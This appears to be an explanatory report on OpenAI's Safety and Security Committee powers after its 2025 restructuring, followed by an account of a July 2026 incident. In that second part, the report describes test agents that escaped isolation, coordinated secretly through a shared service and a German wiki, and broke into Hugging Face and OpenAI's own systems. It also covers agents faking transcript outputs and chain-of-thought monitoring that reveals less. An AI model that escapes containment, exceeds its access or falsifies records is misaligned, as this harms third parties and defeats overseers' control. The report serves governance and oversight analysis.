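The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's recapitalization because states supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's review took just over a year. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and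 a half of investigation and negotiation.

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business when OpenAI restructured. It appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. In a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring, based on a list of commitments. Delaware announced very similar conditions the next day. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General notes that the state relied on what OpenAI had told it.

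### What the committee can decide

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. Under the memorandum, it oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security practices for developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. This may be the most valuable information right in the agreement, because managers who need approval for an action must first tell the committee about it.

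But the memorandum doesn't specify which actions relate to safety and security. The release of a powerful model surely does. A training run or internal deployment is more doubtful, because the approval right only has to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. If the committee mostly reviewed releases then, management could argue that it never needed approval for anything before release.

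The committee can halt releases. It may also be able to stop a training run, but only if halting a release is an example of the strong steps it can take and not the strongest of them. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, which supports the broader reading. Even on the narrower reading, it could probably insist on better monitoring of a model that only staff use, since the memorandum doesn't limit safeguards to released models.

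Another clause requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. It doesn't apply to the managers who decide whether a matter reaches the board.

### What the chair is entitled to see

Kolter is a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC, so the Delaware Code gives him no right to inspect the PBC's records. The memorandum gives the SSC's chair these rights instead:

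- to attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees
- to receive all information "regularly shared" with the PBC's board, on any subject
- to receive any additional information shared with that board about the safety and security of AI

Kolter can attend committee meetings as well as board meetings, but he has no right to join a phone call between two directors. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, the Delaware court accepted that a board can openly set up a committee that excludes a director. The PBC's board can't exclude Kolter this way, because he can attend the committee's meetings. The memorandum makes no exception for legal advice or trade secrets, although the underlying contracts might.

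The information rights leave a gap for one-off papers that aren't obviously about safety. A paper about a huge order of computing power, for example, might count as purely financial, yet an expert like Kolter could infer from it that OpenAI was about to train a much larger model. He would hear about the order if the directors discussed it at a meeting, but boards can also act by written consent without meeting, as the nonprofit's board did when it set out the SSC's powers in 2024. The memorandum also sets no deadline for sending Kolter anything.

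California's memorandum describes the right as covering information shared with the PBC "Board", while the Delaware Department of Justice refers to information shared with PBC "directors". Delaware's wording seems broader, because it could include a private briefing for two or three directors. Read literally, it would even cover a safety report that staff sent to Altman, who is a PBC director. But a court would probably find that Altman receives such reports as chief executive rather than as a director, and Delaware's wording comes from a press release, so Kolter would be unwise to rely on it.

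### If management never tells the PBC's board

Kolter's right to information under the clause depends entirely on what the PBC's board receives. If managers train a model with dangerous capabilities and don't tell that board, they haven't breached the clause. The clause could even make matters slightly worse, because a manager who wants to keep something from the SSC now has a reason to keep it from the PBC's directors as well.

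The committee's power to review safety practices could fill some of this gap. It covers model development, so the committee can reasonably ask about projects long before a release, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the committee require reports from management. But the power to review doesn't oblige anyone to volunteer information, so the committee has to know enough to ask. The memorandum also sets no deadline for management to answer.

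The clause on support for the Foundation is more promising. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. As publicly described, the rights of Anthropic's trustees are weaker, and the company can refuse some of their requests.

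The clause has weaknesses too. The Foundation's full board makes the final decision, and most of its members, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board. Access to research must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property, which gives a reluctant manager grounds to object. The clause also refers to "programmatic support" and doesn't mention the SSC, so management might argue that it exists to help the Foundation's charitable work. That argument would be weak, since overseeing the PBC is part of how the Foundation pursues its mission.

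| Right | What it could reveal about a project the PBC's board hasn't heard of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's right to information | Nothing | Covers only what the PBC's board receives |
| Chair's right to attend meetings | Nothing, unless someone mentions the project | Management influences the agenda |
| Approval right | The project, before it goes ahead | Management may decide that it doesn't need approval |
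| Power to review | The project, if the committee asks the right question | No published deadline for an answer |
| Support from the PBC | Research, models and the staff who know about them | The Foundation has to ask, and Altman sits on the board that settles disputes |

The committee could combine the last two rights by making a standing request for a list of all large training runs and all models in internal use, with the latest test results. If managers refused, the Foundation's board could overrule them. If they left a project off the list, they would be giving a false answer to a direct question, which is much harder to defend than silence. The committee may already receive such a list, but there is no public evidence that it does.

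Committee members who sit on the PBC's board can also demand its records under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code. They could request a file that Kolter had heard about but couldn't demand himself.

### The unpublished documents

The scope of these rights depends on three documents that OpenAI had not published by September 2026. The 2024 resolution on the committee's powers and the contract that creates its approval right could settle whether a training run needs the committee's approval. Whether the committee can borrow an engineer to examine a run could depend on the agreement on support for the Foundation.

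OpenAI must promptly send California the approval contract and any material amendments to it. The Foundation must also tell the state in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum has no similar rule for the support agreement, though the state may have seen a draft during its review. The attorney general can therefore check some of the terms, but employees and the public can't, so an engineer can't find out from public sources whether a project needed the committee's approval.

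OpenAI may have good reasons to keep parts of these contracts confidential, particularly any technical details about access to its systems. But publishing the definition of "safety and security" seems unlikely to reveal a secret.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 is the best public evidence that information has reached the committee in time. He described two formal requests for delay and other delays caused by requests for data, and said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

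The committee asked for more data, evidently because it had noticed that something was missing from what management first sent, and the release did not go ahead until the committee had an answer. OpenAI's directors had no comparable review in 2022, when several of them learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant. In his published testimony, he doesn't name the models or say what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

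There is less public evidence from later in 2026. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on a TechCrunch report, states that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. It adds that by September Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents. OpenAI later dropped plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano* in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. The SSC may have insisted on this, or management may have decided without pressure from it.

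### Overlapping boards and part-time overseers

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance clause by clause. It accepted that the SSC's power to halt releases was working, citing Kolter's testimony, but found the people and resources behind that power much less satisfactory.

Its first criticism is that the two boards are almost the same. By its count, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run businesses that are OpenAI customers.

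The overlap means the Foundation gets little independent scrutiny from its own board. Directors who have accepted management's account at a PBC meeting are unlikely to challenge it when they meet again as the Foundation's board. A director who presses too hard about safety might also lose their PBC seat, because the PBC's other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any 12 months. Kolter does not face this risk because he has no PBC seat.

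One argument for some overlap is that directors who serve on both boards know the business and can inspect the PBC's records. A Foundation board with only outsiders would be more independent but might know even less. The best arrangement is probably a mix with more outsiders than OpenAI has.

Money could also affect the Foundation as a whole, because it will receive additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this might bias the SSC towards approving releases. The incentive is indirect, since the shares would go to a charity rather than to the committee's members. But directors who want the Foundation to do a lot of good may still find it hard to ignore.

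The complaint about staff is more serious. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the PBC. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, announced five hires to run grant and philanthropy programmes, finance and operations. One of them, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, leads a programme that will support independent testing of AI models, but it is a grant programme, not a team that works for the SSC.

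The Foundation may have staff it hasn't announced, and the committee can presumably borrow employees from the PBC, but those employees would be checking the work of their own colleagues and managers. Part-time directors can't read thousands of pages of test results themselves, so a wider right to information might not help them much unless someone can go through the material for them. Two or three technical experts on the Foundation's payroll would make a big difference and cost very little relative to its stake in OpenAI, which was worth close to $200 billion.

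The memorandum requires the PBC to provide whatever the Foundation reasonably needs. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, overstates the terms when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. If the Foundation's board never asks for staff for the committee, it is hard to say that the PBC has broken the agreement.

Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain thinks this ignores the Foundation's role as an overseer. The answer is less revealing than the group suggests, because the question was about research staff, but it is still an odd way for the chair of both boards to describe a body that is supposed to be able to overrule the PBC on safety.

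The OpenAI Foundation states that the Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", and credits the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the arrangement. The critics mostly accept that the committee has this authority, but the statement doesn't answer their question about who does the work.

### The second independent director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to ensure that at least one director besides the SSC's chair served only on the Foundation's board. It met this requirement on 9 September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees.

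Christiano also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The memorandum did not require OpenAI to make the second director an observer. It is unclear from the announcement whether he receives the same information as Kolter.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, because it leaves only two of 11 directors without a seat on the PBC's board. That is a fair criticism about votes, but Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote for the flow of information, since he is well placed to notice when a report leaves out an important test. But he too has other work, advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stays out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

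Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can say very little about the SSC by that standard, because nearly everything they know about its work comes from Kolter's testimony.

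### The annual report

The PBC also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Since the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the first report seemed due around the end of October 2026. There was no sign of one by early December, although OpenAI could have published it without attracting attention. The memorandum doesn't give a date, so OpenAI might argue that "annually" means once in each calendar or financial year.

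Without a report, there is no official account of how the SSC has used its rights. Even a published report might not include one, because the memorandum doesn't require it to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC had delayed models, how it learned of incidents, and what staff and funding it had. The group wanted numbers for staff and funding so that readers could compare them from year to year.

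It also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the committee would keep its rights after a stock market listing, which the company was planning for 2027 or sooner. The memorandum offers some protection because neither OpenAI nor California can end it without the other's written consent, but the approval contract might have different terms.

### Can the states make up for what the committee isn't told?

The attorneys general can enforce the agreement, and California can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, but they first have to find out that something has gone wrong. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't schedule any meetings with the SSC, so the state could go a year without hearing from the directors who know most about safety.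 Either side could easily fix this by inviting Kolter to the meetings.

In May 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provided independent oversight, according to the Economic Security Project. Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, the July breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance and names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants.

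In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

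If the allegation is true, a state with subpoenas and quarterly meetings could not get a full list of incidents, which makes it a poor substitute for a well-informed committee. The lawsuit may also make the committee's work harder. The Foundation and the PBC now have to defend the same case, and a member who questions management sharply in writing could be creating evidence for the other side. But the court could also order OpenAI to hand over the committee's papers, which would show what its members knew before the breach and when they learned it.

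## Warnings that did not reach OpenAI's leaders before the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, although some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs almost two months earlier.

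Nearly all the public evidence about these warnings comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August. Several of the report's admissions embarrass OpenAI, which makes them more believable, but outsiders have little to check them against. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's account is almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's includes code and evidence from its systems.

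### Fifty-four days

Many AI agents ran at once in the test, each on its own task. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they all used, and the agents gradually came to use the service as a message board.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What the agents had done |
|---|---|---|
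| About 26 May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and unauthorized internet access | Left one another messages for two weeks |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to the hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it | Gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
| 5 July | Responders found that the agents had administrator access and took the service offline | Overloaded the service until it failed |
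| 7 July | Testing resumed | Got back onto the internet early the next day |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led responders to start shutting down the test | Begun taking over some of OpenAI's own research systems |

The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the first observation. OpenAI linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

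OpenAI's public account of these events changed over the summer. After OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference in early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July. Three weeks later, the technical report dated the first observation to late May. OpenAI may have learned of the May observation only during its investigation, which would show how little attention that observation had received.

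### Unseen, misjudged and not passed on

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening. OpenAI already had software that scans models' chains of thought for misbehavior, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often described their cheating openly in their working notes. But OpenAI improved its monitors after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of incidents. They may also do worse on newer models. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior in Astra than in its predecessor.

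The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two attacks because it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI anyway, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

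On 27 June, by contrast, staff saw important evidence and misjudged it. The responders had worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, neither of which was part of the hacking test. An on-call engineer could easily have taken the alert alone as a sign that the test was working, because such a test produces suspicious traffic by design.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July looks like a similar mistake. Staff knew by then that agents had taken control of the shared service. They blocked the known route, removed the exposed credentials and restarted the tests. They treated the episode as a security hole to close and did not understand that the models would probably look for another.

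The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know it existed or see why it mattered. The late-May observation does not seem to have reached them either. OpenAI did not say which team made it or whom that team told. Someone may have sent the leaders a note that they never read, or read without grasping its importance. Meanwhile, rebuilding the shared service wiped the message board, so the leaders removed an important warning sign from the live system without knowing it was there.

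These "leaders" were the people responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The technical report doesn't cover what Altman or the directors knew before 19 July.

OpenAI described its responsibility differently in two documents on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, it wrote that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI accepted that staff ought to have acted on what they saw.

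### What the committee heard, and when

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require reports and halt a release, first appears in the public record of the breach on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. The members had therefore probably heard about the breach by the day the public did, 56 days after the first observation. On 24 July a spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

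None of these statements gives the date of the first briefing. In its published accounts, OpenAI also does not say whether anyone told the SSC about the late-May observation, the advice on 27 June or the compromised service on 5 July, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the tests. A briefing on new controls could easily leave out who had missed the earlier warnings.

The technical report ends by stating that OpenAI's established safety governance processes covered the investigation and the fixes. It describes what the SAG and the SSC generally do, but not what either concluded.

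A release review would not have brought the main model to the committee's attention, because the model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of staff used. Zico Kolter's right to information as the committee's chair would not have helped either, unless someone had told the board at OpenAI's business arm.

### Why a right to reports was not enough

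If the SSC had been entitled to a written report within a day of every serious incident, it could have received an honest one on 6 July. The report would have explained that agents had taken control of a shared service the day before, that staff had taken the service offline and closed the known route, and that tests would resume on 7 July. It would not have mentioned the message board, because the leaders writing it did not know about it. The committee would have received everything it was entitled to and still misunderstood the incident in the same way management did.

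Such a report could still have been useful. A committee member with technical expertise might have asked why models under test had sought control of the service, and whether it was wise to restart so soon. Someone new to an incident sometimes notices what tired responders have missed. But the committee would have had about a day to ask, and management would have had to wait for the answer.

Access to the raw records would not have been enough, because the later message board alone held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The directors would have done better to ask for a short list of every security alert that staff had confirmed without stopping the activity behind it, with the reason for each decision and the name of the person who made it. The advice on 27 June would have been on that list. Staff can compile such a list even when, as in this case, they don't understand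 what an incident means.

Asking staff directly might have revealed the late-May observation. Directors could ask every team that runs models whether it has seen one reach the internet or contact other agents without permission. A team that thinks an episode is too minor to report may still mention it if asked.

California's staff channel was available in May, but the team may not have thought the episode serious enough to qualify. If someone had filed a report on 26 May, the company would have had until 30 June to share it with directors, or until 30 September if it had already shared that quarter's reports.

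### The new escalation rules

OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behavior. For the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm. If both targets are met, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of being flagged.

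On 27 June, staff left the test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, and they could not have done so because their own inquiry had confirmed the activity. The time limit could also have helped on 19 July. Two hours and 40 minutes after that day's alert, the agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's secure stores, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. A pause within an hour would probably have kept the agents from reading the secrets.

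Both examples assume that the alert would have counted as severe. OpenAI is still developing the triggers that assign a severity level to each kind of behavior and set the response. Its examples of such behavior are trying to get past a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and getting around another company's security controls. The agents had done at least one of these by the end of May.

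The planned rules also cover misbehavior that employees notice themselves, as the team did in May. But the published 30-minute targets apply to alerts from monitors, and OpenAI has not announced a deadline for passing on employees' observations.

The company also plans to specify which teams must join a response and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. The technical report lists these decisions without naming the people or posts that will make them. The rule on restarts could be especially valuable because a named person who has to sign off has a strong reason to ask the on-call team first. On 7 July the tests resumed without the incident's leaders knowing everything their own staff had found.

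A strict pause rule could make researchers lose a lot of work if monitors flagged many agents by mistake, since the July tests launched tens of thousands of them. Researchers might then push for a higher threshold or start treating alerts as routine. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered a page, which would help with missed alerts but not with a badly chosen threshold.

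### Does any trigger reach the committee?

OpenAI has published no rule that requires anyone to tell the SSC about an incident. The 30-minute notices go to security and research staff, and the technical report mentions the committee only in its closing description of general oversight. The company's unpublished incident plan may contain such a rule. If it doesn't, a severe alert could lead to a pause, an investigation and a restart before any committee member heard about it.

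OpenAI could easily fix this by notifying Kolter whenever a severe alert leads to a pause, and again before a restart. A message of two or three sentences would be enough. It should include anything staff had seen but could not yet explain, since waiting for a full explanation would repeat the problem of early July.

OpenAI published another set of rules on 16 September, after keeping quiet about a different incident. For about two months, its agents had treated a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers discovered this in late August. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer a complaint about executives. Nolan reports that the company did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI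 told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the company also argued that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag unexpected behavior by a model. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have been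 a complex case, so the framework would have set no deadline for disclosing the incident that had drawn most attention to the problem.

The framework gives employees like those on the late-May team a clear place to report what they notice. But it is mainly about public disclosure, and The Korea Times' account of the process mentions no step at which the SSC is told of a case. There could therefore be a target date for telling the public about a minor incident but none for telling the committee. Regulators may have a stronger claim to be told than either the public or the committee. Nolan explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

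### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

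The investigators' work gives good evidence about what the agents did, but it cannot confirm who at OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late-May observation. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so the investigators had almost none on the days around 27 June and 5 July. Their seven agreed questions covered the models, the models' instructions and behavior, and the test. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and they did not see its technical report before publication.

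The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. They could request datasets but could not search the company's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered roughly $400,000 of computing credits for the analysis.

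The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and too readily adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. The two statements may refer to different records, and the fakes the researchers noticed were small, obvious tests. Still, a committee that asks for logs should also ask whether the models could have altered them.

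Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and investigators had only days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, pointed out that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to keep its access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that outsiders can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also want to protect their intellectual property.

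The investigators acknowledged most of these limits but defended the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had offered two days, then invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. It also raised its usage limits so they could analyze the material faster. The investigators argued that it was valuable to bring in outsiders while the company was still working out what had happened. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and had disclosed relevant incidents.

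Wildeford's comparison is a little unfair about the evidence, because OpenAI preserved the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July and gave the investigators records of the later message board. The complaint about scope is much stronger. METR had earlier proposed that investigations like this one should ask whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, but the agreed questions left that out. The news about the German wiki came little more than a week after the investigators published their findings. With more time but the same terms, the investigators still would not have learned who knew about the message board before the breach, or whom they told. The SSC can ask management those questions itself.
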